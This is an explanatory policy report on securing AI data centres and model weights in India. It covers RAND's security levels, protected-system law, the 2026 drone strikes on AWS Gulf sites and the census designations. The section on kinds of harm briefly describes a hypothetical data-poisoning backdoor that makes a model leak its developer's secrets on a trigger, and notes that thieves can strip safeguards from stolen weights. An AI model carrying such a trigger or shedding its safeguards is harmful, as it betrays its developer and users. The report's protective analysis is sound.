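# Security rules for AI infrastructure in India and in comparable jurisdictions

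## What AI infrastructure is and how governments make infrastructure critical

AI infrastructure is the data centres, training compute and model assets that companies and governments use to build and run artificial intelligence. Training compute means clusters of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that work together for weeks or months to produce a model. Model assets are the training code, the training data, the credentials that give access to them, and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are the most important of these assets because anyone who copies them can run the model.

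India is building data centres fast, and several of its laws already affect their security. Whether India should also write separate security rules for AI infrastructure depends on what needs protecting, who holds it, which attackers it must withstand, and how a government can impose a duty on the right party.

### From the grid connection to the weights file

A large AI data centre receives electricity at high voltage through a substation, and transformers step it down. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reports that such sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and that their demand swings fast and far enough to cause problems for the grid as well as the building. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which chillers and pumps remove, often using a lot of water. The equipment sits in an ordinary industrial building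 with fences, guards and locked doors.

Inside the data centre, racks hold servers, each with several AI chips. Fast links join the servers into one cluster, because a large training run splits a single calculation across thousands of chips. Optical cables connect the cluster to the outside world. Scheduling software assigns jobs to chips, and its administrators can typically stop a job or replace it with another. Storage holds the training data, saved copies of the half-trained model and eventually the finished weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), puts the weights of leading models at terabytes, so the most valuable thing in the building may fit on a handful of drives. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, though developers will probably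 move them back into data centres.

One company can own all of this, but ownership is often split among several. A colocation operator owns the building, power equipment and cooling, and rents out space. A cloud provider may fill that space with its own servers and sell computing time. Its customer might be a bank or a start-up, and the weights belong to a model developer, who may own no hardware. Colocation operators matter a great deal in India, where colocation brings major developers 85–90% of their data-centre revenue, according to the rating agency ICRA's *Data Centres* (2025). That is shifting somewhat, as the property firm JLL expects the largest cloud companies to build nearly 30% of new capacity for themselves, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026).

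The split matters because a legal duty has to fall on somebody. A landlord can strengthen the fence and test the generators, but usually has no access to a tenant's files and may not know which tenant is training a model. The developer controls who can copy the weights but has no control over the substation. A rule addressed to "the data centre" will in practice apply to the landlord and may not cover the weights.

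### Four kinds of harm

Researchers have studied the theft of model assets more than any other harm. A thief avoids the cost of training a model, which is far higher than the cost of running one: RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief can also remove the safeguards that often reside in the weights and pass on an unrestricted version. The best-known leak is that of Meta's language model LLaMA, which someone with access put online in March 2023, after Meta had given copies to outside researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Thefts may still have occurred, since many of the national security experts RAND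 interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Tampering with training changes what a model does but leaves the model in place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who poisons the training data so that the finished model reveals its developer's secrets when a trigger appears. The owner may not notice, because nothing is missing. If the data came from somewhere else, the attacker may never need to enter the data centre.

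A failed chiller or a bad software update can interrupt an AI service without any attack. The Indian government told the lower house of parliament that Mumbai and neighbouring Navi Mumbai hold 790 MW of data centre capacity, out of a little over 1,500 MW nationally, according to *India's data centre capacity has grown from 375 MW in 2020*. A long grid failure around Mumbai would therefore leave about half the country's capacity running on generators and dependent on fuel deliveries. An interrupted training run can usually resume from its last saved copy, but a hospital or bank that relies on a running model loses access as soon as the service stops.

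Physical attack seemed a remote possibility until drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Attackers may aim to damage the facility itself or to cause one of the other harms. RAND, for example, listed armed break-ins and even military takeover among the ways to steal model weights.

### RAND's security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND therefore created a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, in which each level describes defences that should hold against one class of operation. The classes differ in how many people and how much time and money they involve.

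| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
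| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The boundary between ordinary criminals and states falls between SL3 and SL4. A state has ten times the staff and budget, but its larger advantages are hard to buy. It has legal cover at home, can intercept communications networks, and employs people who recruit spies or enter buildings. It also has tools from earlier operations, so another attack costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND listed 38 methods of stealing weights and rated eight as probably out of reach for crime syndicates and less capable attackers, but feasible for states. Each of the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year.

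The ratings are also less certain in the upper half of the scale. RAND based them on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so it words the higher levels more cautiously. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. The number of attackers assumed at each level may also become outdated quickly. Sella Nevo, the scale's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If so, ten criminals may soon be able to do what once took many more.

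No company met even SL3 in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). By early 2026 some developers had committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records, and others had made no public commitment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to algorithmic know-how, which is harder to guard than weights because people can disclose it in conversation. They think a company could reach the third level within a recognisable corporate structure. The top two would require isolated facilities and government-standard vetting of staff, take years to prepare, and perhaps need a government's help. States therefore have a practical reason to get involved, because developers cannot grant security clearances themselves.

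RAND designed the scale to address only theft, so it leaves out the poisoning of training data and the availability of the service. A law that required only SL3 would not ensure that a site could survive a power cut.

### Three ways to attach a duty

Designation is the oldest of the three techniques that recur in India and abroad. An official decides that a named system, site or operator is important enough for stricter security duties, and that decision imposes them. Under section 70 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000, for example, a government can declare a particular computer resource a "protected system". Officials can choose exactly the systems whose loss would cause harm, including small ones. But a new cluster stays outside the rules until officials have learned of it, assessed it and issued a decision.

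Under a capacity threshold, the rules automatically cover every data centre above a given size, usually measured in megawatts of computing load, so no one has to select facilities individually. India already applies size tests to data centres for other purposes. Prokerala's *Large AI data centres require environmental clearance* (2026) reports that AI data centres proposed as building projects need environmental clearance once their built-up area exceeds 20,000 square metres. Size is easy to measure, hard to hide and a good guide to how much an outage would disrupt, but it is a poor guide to what a data centre stores. A 10 MW threshold would cover a huge hall of ordinary office data but not a 3 MW room containing a leading model's weights. A legislature can use another automatic test, such as whom the data centre serves. The law firm Hamilton Locke's *The Commonwealth's data centre and AI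 infrastructure expectations* describes Australia's critical infrastructure law as a separate compliance question for data centres that serve government or regulated sectors.

Governments can also attach security terms to something an operator wants, such as a licence, a subsidy or a public contract. This technique is the best able to reach the model developer, because the government can include terms about model weights in the deal. The terms bind only those who take the deal, and perhaps only while they need it. Belfield's proposal is the strong version because it would make oversight a condition of accumulating the advanced chips that every frontier training run needs.

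India has fewer of these levers than might be expected, and it does not use all of them. The electronics ministry, MeitY, says the government gives no subsidy for setting up data centres, which private companies mostly build, own and run, according to NBM&CW's *India's Data Centre Capacity Grows Fourfold to 1,575 MW*. But the government does subsidise computing time through the IndiaAI Mission, and it offers eligible foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047. States add their own incentives. In October 2026 the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, advised states to tie those incentives to measurable outcomes and to treat colocation separately from active computing services. Its framework has states weigh proposals under four headings, which Prokerala's *NITI Aayog unveils data‑centre evaluation framework to guide states on sustainable growth* (2026) lists as infrastructure availability,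 environmental sustainability, economic value and readiness, so security has no heading of its own.

### India's capacity, and what "infrastructure status" means

India's data centre capacity grew from about 375 MW in 2020 to 1.57 GW in August 2026, according to a government factsheet that the news agency IANS covered in *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). The government projects nearly 8 GW by 2030, with roughly $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion announced. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026), put the 2025 total at 2.2 GW, well above the official figure. Only 275 MW of that was dedicated to AI, but it forecasts 6,546 MW of AI capacity by 2030.

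Most of the AI infrastructure that India might want to protect does not exist yet. The property consultancy Knight Frank counted 8.33 GW of data centre capacity in the pipeline in June 2026, of which 5.41 GW was still at an early stage, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW* (2026). Some of it will probably never be built. The sites are also getting bigger, with projects above 50 MW making up 55% of planned capacity, according to IANS's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026). Because the strongest defences depend on a building's layout, rules issued before construction would cost operators much less than rules issued afterwards.

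Many of these projects already qualify for "infrastructure status", a financing category that readers often mistake for a security classification. In October 2022 the finance ministry added data centres to its master list of infrastructure sub-sectors, in a notification reproduced as *Data Centres & Energy Storage Systems included in Harmonized Master List* (2022). To qualify, a data centre needs a dedicated building and at least 5 MW of IT load, which is the power its computing equipment draws, but it does not have to pass any security test. The status gives operators institutional credit on easier terms and a better chance of foreign investment, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Accords Infrastructure Status To Data Centres With Over 5 MW Capacity*. The ministry kept data centres on the list when updating it in September 2025. In June 2026 the Central Board of Direct Taxes used that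 list to define eligible businesses under the Income-tax Act, in *Notification No. 70/2026* (2026).

Critical information infrastructure (CII), which is defined in a separate statute, is a computer resource whose loss would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, public health or safety. CII status brings security duties and the attention of a specialist agency, the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC). A data centre can have either infrastructure status or CII status without the other. A 200 MW campus may borrow on infrastructure terms without having any CII duties. A government server room may have those duties even if it is far too small for the finance ministry's list.

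Officials also describe data centres in terms that can be mistaken for a legal status. NITI Aayog has called them "critical infrastructure", and Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, spoke of "strategic national infrastructure" in May 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *India's data centre capacity likely to grow up to 8 GW* (2026). Neither phrase has legal effect. A data centre's computers become a protected system only when a government declares them one under section 70.

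## The drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone struck close to a third AWS site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before, and Iran was hitting back at Gulf states that host American bases. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, calls the strikes the first use of military force against public cloud infrastructure. The sites were general cloud facilities that served banks and delivery apps, but an AI campus relies on the same kinds of chillers, generators and power feeds.

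### What failed, and for how long

The first drone hit at about 4:30 pm UAE time. (RUSI puts the strikes before sunrise, but the 4:30 am in AWS's log is US Pacific time.) The strike started a fire, and the fire department shut off both the building's power and its backup generators while fighting it, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck the data centre. It confirmed they were drones nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, as The Stack noted. Its statement, preserved in Pingoru's copy of the company's status posts, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), listed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

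The failures affected most of what cloud customers rent, including virtual servers, file storage, databases and the web console for managing them. About 80 AWS services in the UAE had problems on the morning of 2 March, based on figures in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. DroneXL (2026) later counted 110 across both countries. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* says that at least three large UAE banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem reported disruptions.

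AWS first estimated that it would need several hours to reconnect the burning UAE site, and by the next day it expected recovery to take at least a day. Pingoru lists the incidents as resolved on 21 April, but nine days later AWS said that restoring the UAE region would take several months, and 37 services there were still marked "disrupted", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already restored backups elsewhere or copied out what they could still reach. AWS has not disclosed how many others lost data, or how much, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused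 Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*.

### What Iran said it was doing

Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to find out how such centres support "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AWS declined to comment and that it is not known whether the strikes affected American military computing. In early April Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain (China Daily, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles, and Euronews (2026) reported no response from Amazon or Bahraini officials. The April claim at least fits the timing of AWS's losses, since a second group of Bahrain data centres failed that month.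 The July claim is harder to assess because the whole region had been offline since April.

RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE sites, but highly unlikely that it knew whether they hosted any American or Israeli military work. If that is right, a data centre can become a target because of who its owner does business with elsewhere, and a site manager can do little about that.

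It is uncertain whether the laws of war protect data centres like these. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Desmarais (2026), in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, that the strike was very likely unlawful because the target was probably purely civilian. RUSI is more cautious. An attacker may lawfully hit a site with both military and civilian uses if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud providers publish neither their client lists nor where they host each client's work, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a site is purely civilian or also has military uses.

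### Why the nearby backup sites were not enough

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", which are groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and network links. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones in a region lie within 100 km of each other so that data can pass between them with very little delay. A customer can run a service in several zones at once and barely notice when one fails. AWS built its main storage service, S3, to survive the total loss of one zone.

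The war tested this design four times, as the status posts on Pingoru and the report by Markovic show.

| Region and date | Zones out of action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, 1 March | One of three | S3 kept working normally |
| Bahrain, 2 March | One | AWS moved traffic for most services away, and existing servers in the other zones kept running |
| UAE, by 2 March | Two of three | Storage and databases failed at high rates across the region |
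| Bahrain, April | Two | The whole region went offline |

The design could cope with the loss of one zone but not of a second. That is reasonable protection against fires, floods and power cuts, which seldom disable two separate sites in the same week. But an attacker can choose to hit both, and another 100 km makes little difference to weapons that can cross the Gulf. Iran sent more than 540 drones and 165 ballistic missiles at the UAE, according to an Emirati military count cited by 404 Media.

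Software could repair only part of the damage. AWS explained in a post on Pingoru that by 3 March customers in the UAE could save new files and read them back, but full access to older files depended on repairing the damaged sites. A copy in a distant region would have solved the problem, but TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers are responsible for making one. Many have a reason not to, because moving data within a region costs less than sending it further away, and some governments forbid certain data to leave the country.

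That last obstacle is smaller in India than in Bahrain, because an operator in India can keep a second copy a thousand kilometres away without sending it abroad. But about half of the country's capacity is around Mumbai, and an operator there trying to save money may well keep the backup nearby.

### What a rule can require, and what only a state can supply

In RUSI's commentary, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia expect growing pressure on governments to treat data centres as critical infrastructure. They argue that most governments do not know which essential services depend on which cloud sites, or where those sites are, and should make finding out a priority. They leave open whether a state should order physical protection for foreign-owned data centres, and what the owners would have to do in return. India will have to answer both questions, since it is using a tax holiday to attract foreign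 cloud providers.

*Cloud to ground*, published in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), takes a firmer view. It argues that the systems that kept running were the best distributed rather than the most heavily fortified, and that a nationally owned data centre gives a country little autonomy if it stops working when struck. AWS later admitted to permanent losses, which undercut the article's suggestion that Iran had failed to cause lasting disruption. The advice to distribute systems is sounder, provided that they are spread across separate regions. Customers with copies elsewhere could recover, but data stored only in the worst-hit places is gone.

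Spreading workloads across sites protects AI infrastructure less than it protects a banking app, because a training run depends on one tightly linked cluster that the owner cannot simply shift to another city. If the cluster burns down, a remote copy of the weights saves the model, but the owner still needs replacement chips. The head of one AWS partner company told Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, that computing capacity is already scarce. Each extra copy of the weights also gives a thief another chance to steal them, so a rule that required remote copies would have to require equally strong defences wherever they were kept.

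Still, rules can require a good deal of operators. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones (2026) in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that remote copies are the cheapest way to protect data. Many operators already install blast-proof windows, reinforced doors and vehicle barriers, mostly to guard against car bombs and intruders. A regulator could make these compulsory, but they do little against an attack from above. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Kahn, pointed out that chillers and generators often stand in the open, and that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre fully offline. A rule could require operators to shield that equipment or spread it out.

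The most extreme option is to build underground. The owner of an American bunker firm told Jones that a hardened underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price of building above ground, and takes more than three years to build. That might be sensible for a small vault that holds model weights, but it would be very hard to justify for a 200 MW campus.

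Regulators cannot make data centre companies run their own air defences, so the state has to provide radar, interceptors and warnings of an attack. James Shires of Virtual Routes, a British think tank, suggested to Desmarais that critical infrastructure status could bring data centres under a national missile shield. He also said that they are not the highest priority for defence in a missile war, and that refineries and desalination plants are often more attractive targets. Interceptors are limited, and RUSI says one of Iran's aims is to run down its enemies' stocks. Critical status would make a data centre eligible for protection without determining its priority. It is probably more useful for imposing duties on operators than for securing air defence.

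Those duties matter in peacetime too. In September 2025 a fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon disrupted public services. The fire was not an attack, so interceptors would not have helped. An operator can limit that kind of loss with barriers that stop a fire from spreading and a working copy at another site, and a regulator can order and inspect both.

### Who would guard an AI campus in India

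A private AI campus in India would normally hire its own guards. The main state alternative is the Central Industrial Security Force (CISF), a paramilitary force under the home ministry that provides armed guards for sensitive public and private sites, according to ThePrint's *Centre sanctions CISF cover for NATGRID Bengaluru campus* (2026). The company has to request the personnel and pay for them under the Central Industrial Security Force Act, 1968, which parliament extended to private companies in 2009.

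The closest precedent is NATGRID, the national intelligence grid, which combines data from intelligence and police databases for counter-terrorism work. In May 2026 the home ministry approved 76 CISF posts for its campus in Bengaluru. The CISF already guarded its headquarters in Delhi against terrorist attack and sabotage. The size of a deployment is a poor guide to the value of a site, because a week before the Bengaluru approval the CISF had sent 90 people to guard a cultural centre in Delhi.

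NATGRID belongs to the government, however, and its importance to national security is obvious. The owner of a private campus would have a harder time showing the same, especially a colocation operator who may not know what the tenants are running. The same hall might hold a retailer's accounts one year and the weights of a leading AI model the next. Armed guards would help against a break-in but would not stop a hacker with a stolen password.

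Business Today reports that the CISF is now also the nodal (lead) agency for protecting critical infrastructure from rogue drones, according to its director general, Praveer Ranjan. He says it is developing a training centre at Behror, in Rajasthan, as a centre of excellence for drone and anti-drone technology. It is unclear whether a private AI campus would count as critical infrastructure for this purpose. A protected-system declaration under section 70 would not settle this, because it covers computer resources and does not clearly extend to the building or its power supply.

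CISF cover would protect the campus against only some drones. A force with this remit might deal with a small commercial drone that films the site or drops explosives on a chiller. The drones that hit the UAE were Shaheds, long-range military weapons that came alongside ballistic missiles. Against an attack like that, the campus would depend on India's armed forces, which would also have cities, air bases and refineries to defend.

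## India's law on protected systems and the census data centres

Protected-system status is the strictest legal status a computer can have under the Information Technology Act, 2000. The Indian government has given it to bank servers, customs portals and the databases behind the national census, but apparently not yet to a commercial AI cluster. These cases show fairly well what the status would add to a cluster's security and where the law would be poorly suited to one.

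### How a computer becomes a protected system

Section 70(1), which the Income Tax Department's *Protected system* reproduces, allows the "appropriate Government" to give protected-system status, by notice in the Official Gazette, to any computer resource that "directly or indirectly affects the facility of" CII. A computer counts as CII only if its "incapacitation or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on the country, but a protected system need not pass that test. If a bank's payment switch is CII, the government can also give protected status to a less important server that an attacker could use to reach the switch.

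The appropriate government is usually the central government. The Income Tax Department's *Definitions* gives the Act's definition, under which a state government is the appropriate one only for subjects that the Constitution leaves to the states, or where a state law on a shared subject applies. For a private AI campus, it would probably be the central government.

The gazette notice follows an assessment described in NCIIPC's *Guidelines for Identification of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2019). The assessor first estimates how much harm an outage at the organisation would do, using measures such as the number and value of daily transactions, the number of customers, how many hours or weeks would pass before the harm became serious, and which other sectors would suffer. If the effect would be national, the assessor applies similar measures to each of the organisation's processes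 and sorts them into critical and non-critical. The computers that run the critical processes, and their interconnected dependencies, count as critical information infrastructure (CII).

After consulting NCIIPC, the government can then declare the computers CII in an office memorandum, an administrative document that need not appear in the gazette. If it also wants the criminal penalties of section 70 to apply, it must publish a notice declaring them a protected system.

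Formally, NCIIPC identifies CII and the government approves the selection, but someone closer to the machines usually has to propose them. The Puducherry Directorate of Information Technology's *Identification and Notification of Critical Information Infrastructure (CII)* (2016), for example, was an urgent circular asking for lists of equipment to notify. For banks and insurers, the Department of Financial Services coordinates the work between the financial regulators, NCIIPC and MeitY. AI developers have no such supervisor to propose a cluster, though MeitY could presumably do so itself.

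A typical notice names particular applications, adds the computer resources of their "associated dependencies", and lists who may have access. Once the notice takes effect, unauthorised access becomes a serious crime and the operator must follow security rules that the central government issued in 2018.

### NCIIPC and its parent agency

Section 70A allows the central government to put one government organisation in charge of protecting CII, including related research and development. Parliament added the section in 2008, but the government did not appoint NCIIPC until 16 January 2014 (Datta, 2016). The detailed rules for operators followed four years later.

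NCIIPC is a unit of the National Technical Research Organisation (NTRO), India's technical intelligence agency. It is separate from CERT-In, the incident-response agency under MeitY, whose reporting rules apply far more widely. Placing NCIIPC inside NTRO is attractive for AI infrastructure because developers find it hardest to defend model weights against foreign intelligence services, and an agency inside NTRO should know more about those services than an ordinary regulator does. But intelligence agencies are seldom open about their work, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge the quality of NCIIPC's supervision.

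Most of NCIIPC's functions are advisory. NCIIPC says it issues guidelines, shares warnings, helps with plans and develops audit methods, while the basic responsibility for protecting a system stays with whoever runs it. When a threat to CII appears, it may also demand information from, and give directions to, the critical sectors and anyone "serving or having a critical impact on" CII. That wording could cover a cloud company whose AI service a designated bank relies on, even if the cloud company is not itself designated.

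### What the 2018 Rules require

India's *Information Technology (Information Security Practices and Procedures for Protected System) Rules, 2018* apply to any public or private organisation with a protected system. Guidelines from the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) extend the rules, with suitable changes, to critical information infrastructure that the government has declared only by memorandum.

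Each organisation must set up an information security steering committee. Under rule 3, its chair is the chief executive, managing director or, in a government department, the secretary, so the person who controls the budget has to preside over security decisions. The chief information security officer (CISO) is an ordinary member, along with the head of IT, a financial adviser, a representative of NCIIPC and any experts the organisation nominates. SFLC.in's *Information Technology (Information Security Practices and Procedures for Protected System) Rules, 2018* lists the same chairs as the rule, but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal handbook, names the CISO as chair.

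The committee must approve all security policies for the protected system and every significant change to its network or applications. A bank can meet this requirement because it changes its core software cautiously, but an AI developer may alter its training code several times a day, and a committee that includes an outside official could hardly review each change. Whether the rule is workable for AI developers would depend largely on which changes the committee treats as "significant".

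The CISO runs the system's security from day to day and must be a senior manager who reports directly to the head of the organisation and stays in regular contact with NCIIPC. The CISO is also responsible for carrying out the measures that NCIIPC suggests, so these suggestions are not purely optional.

The Rules give a fixed interval for some recurring duties and leave others open.

| Duty | When |
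|---|---|
| Analyse vulnerabilities, threats and risks | At least once a year, and after any significant change or upgrade |
| Review who has access | At least once a year |
| Validate the protected system | Every two years |
| Hold internal and external security audits | "Periodically" |
| Back up logs | Regularly, with no minimum period for keeping them |
| Report cyber incidents to NCIIPC | In a "timely" way, with no limit in hours |

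The risk analysis after an upgrade would suit AI clusters well, because operators often add new generations of chips, which can bring unfamiliar firmware and network equipment. The lack of a deadline for incident reports is a weakness, although CERT-In's rules set one.

Other duties are continuous. The organisation must run a security operations centre that searches the logs for intruders and unusual activity, and a network operations centre that keeps the network available. It must arrange to share logs with NCIIPC so the agency can look for anomalies in real time. It must also keep inventories of hardware and software, document its network design, and write security terms into its contracts with service providers. Its overall security management must follow NCIIPC's guidelines or an industry standard NCIIPC has approved.

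The organisation also needs to draw up a cyber crisis management plan in close coordination with NCIIPC. NCIIPC (2018) advises that the plan should specify how the organisation will tell the agency about incidents, and should leave out detailed network addresses and equipment settings if contractors will see it. If an AI developer's plan included these details, it could help a thief reach the model weights.

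Nearly all of these requirements concern hacking. The Rules require the system to be "stable, resilient and scalable", but they set no standard for fences, generators or fire barriers, and no minimum distance between backup sites. A site could comply fully with the Rules and still be as exposed to drones as Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were.

### Ten years for an intruder, a small penalty for the operator

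Anyone who accesses or tries to access a protected system in breach of section 70 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine. "Access" includes communicating with a computer's memory or processing functions, so a hacker who breaks into a protected cluster commits the offence even if they copy no files.

This section is harder to apply to insiders. An employee with permission to use the cluster might copy the weights and pass them on without gaining unauthorised access. Other offences may cover the copying, but the ten-year sentence would probably not apply unless the employee had exceeded that permission. This is a serious limit for AI developers, since the person who leaked Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 already had access to them.

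Section 70 contains no penalty for an operator who neglects the system. The nearest substitute is section 45, which covers breaches of rules under the Act that have no penalty of their own. AZB & Partners (2025) put the maximum penalty at 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,000), plus compensation of up to 1 million rupees from a company to a person affected by the breach. Those amounts took effect on 30 November 2023, according to Trilegal's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* (2023). Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, gives the previous cap as 25,000 rupees.

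Even the higher amount is trivial compared with the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. A bank has a stronger reason to comply, because its regulator can punish it separately. A private AI developer with no such regulator would need another reason, such as its reputation, its contracts or its relations with the government, because the penalty alone would hardly justify the cost of a security operations centre.

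### The census designation

On 30 March 2026, two days before India's first digital census began, Registrar General Mritunjay Kumar Narayan briefed reporters on the security of the census data. Rediff's *No proof, no benefits* (2026) reported that the census data centres had critical information infrastructure (CII) status. Nadella (2026), in *Ahead of Census 2027, Centre brings data centres under critical information infrastructure*, reported that the government had designated data centres "across the country". If that were right, every commercial AI campus in India would also have become CII.

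The actual designation is much narrower and older. The official press release, reproduced in Tripura Tribune's *Census-2027 briefing by Registrar General in Delhi* (2026), mentions data security measures but no new notice. Narayan was most likely referring to a gazette notice that the Ministry of Home Affairs (2022) issued on 4 November 2022, more than three years earlier.

That notice covers computer resources for three web portals, which manage the census, let households complete their own forms, and run civil registration. It also covers the linked databases and the mobile apps for listing houses, counting people and updating the National Population Register. It names the National Data Centre of the Registrar General's office in Delhi, and a data centre and disaster recovery site at Bengaluru and Lucknow. All of this is CII of the Registrar General's office, which is part of the home ministry.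 The notice does not establish who owns the buildings in Bengaluru and Lucknow.

The home ministry protected the computer systems at the census data centres, not the sites themselves. Its notice refers to "computer resources setup/installed at" the data centres and ties them to the Registrar General's office. If a start-up rented a room beside the census database in Lucknow and trained a model there, its servers would not become protected systems just because they were in the same building. The start-up would benefit from better fences and generators only if the landlord provided them to every tenant.

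A list of systems can also become outdated. PIB's *Census 2027* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, describes a new web application that lets local officers draw census blocks on satellite images. The 2022 notice does not name this application, so it is protected only if it counts as an "associated dependency" of the portals and databases. AI clusters change faster than a census, and a notice naming particular training systems might need updating within a year.

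PIB also reports that the census systems use end-to-end encryption, meet the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and undergo regular outside audits. An operator could adopt all of these measures without any designation. CII status brings in a specialist agency, and the gazette notice exposes intruders to possible prison terms.

### Banks, airports and Aadhaar

The census notice follows a pattern the government had already used for payments. In June 2022 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology declared the systems of the National Payments Corporation of India protected (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2022). These include the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. On the same day the ministry did the same for HDFC Bank, a large private lender (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology,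 2022). By February 2025 it had extended this status to City Union Bank, a much smaller one (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025). The finance ministry protected customs and tax portals in January 2026, in a notice reproduced by TaxGuru (2026).

In April 2022, the government made a much broader protected-system declaration for the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Legality Simplified's *Central Identities Data Repository of UIDAI to be a protected system* lists what the declaration covers.

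| Holder | Notice | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UIDAI | April 2022 | Two named data centres, their security and network operations centres, a forensic laboratory, and "Logistics Infrastructure and Dependencies" |
| National Payments Corporation | June 2022 | UPI and two other shared payment systems |
| HDFC Bank | June 2022 | Core banking and two interbank transfer systems |
| Registrar General's office | November 2022 | Census, civil registration and population register systems |
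| City Union Bank | February 2025 | Core banking and the bank's UPI switch |
| Customs and indirect tax board | January 2026 | Customs gateway, courier clearance and tax portals |

The UIDAI notice is the best model for protecting an entire AI data centre, because it names facilities, and "Logistics Infrastructure" might well include power and cooling. It is less clear whether that wording would survive a legal challenge, because section 70 allows the government to declare only computer resources, and a ministry cannot widen an Act through a notice. UIDAI, as a government body, had little reason to object, but a private landlord facing new costs might object.

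UIDAI's armed guards did not depend on its protected status either. According to Deccan Herald's *UIDAI centre gets CISF cover*, the CISF began guarding its Bengaluru data centre in December 2014. A parliamentary answer in the Parliament Digital Library confirms that the protected status dates from 11 December 2015.

The government can designate privately owned systems as protected. Besides those of HDFC Bank, it has designated eight systems of DIAL, the company that operates Delhi airport, according to The Tribune's *Safety cover for Delhi airport 8 key systems notified as protected*. A single notice can also cover many companies. India Code, the government's online collection of laws, lists a July 2022 notice for certain computer resources of licensed telecom companies. A similar notice might cover a class of AI clusters, but the government would first need a workable definition of the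 class, since AI developers do not hold a common licence.

Most designations have taken time. The Department of Financial Services lists 35 notices between September 2020 and August 2025. The first covered the central bank, and notices for smaller lenders came only near the end. HDFC Bank and ICICI Bank each needed an additional notice within a year of the original. At that pace, a large AI cluster could train several generations of models before a notice covered it.

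### Does the law fit AI infrastructure?

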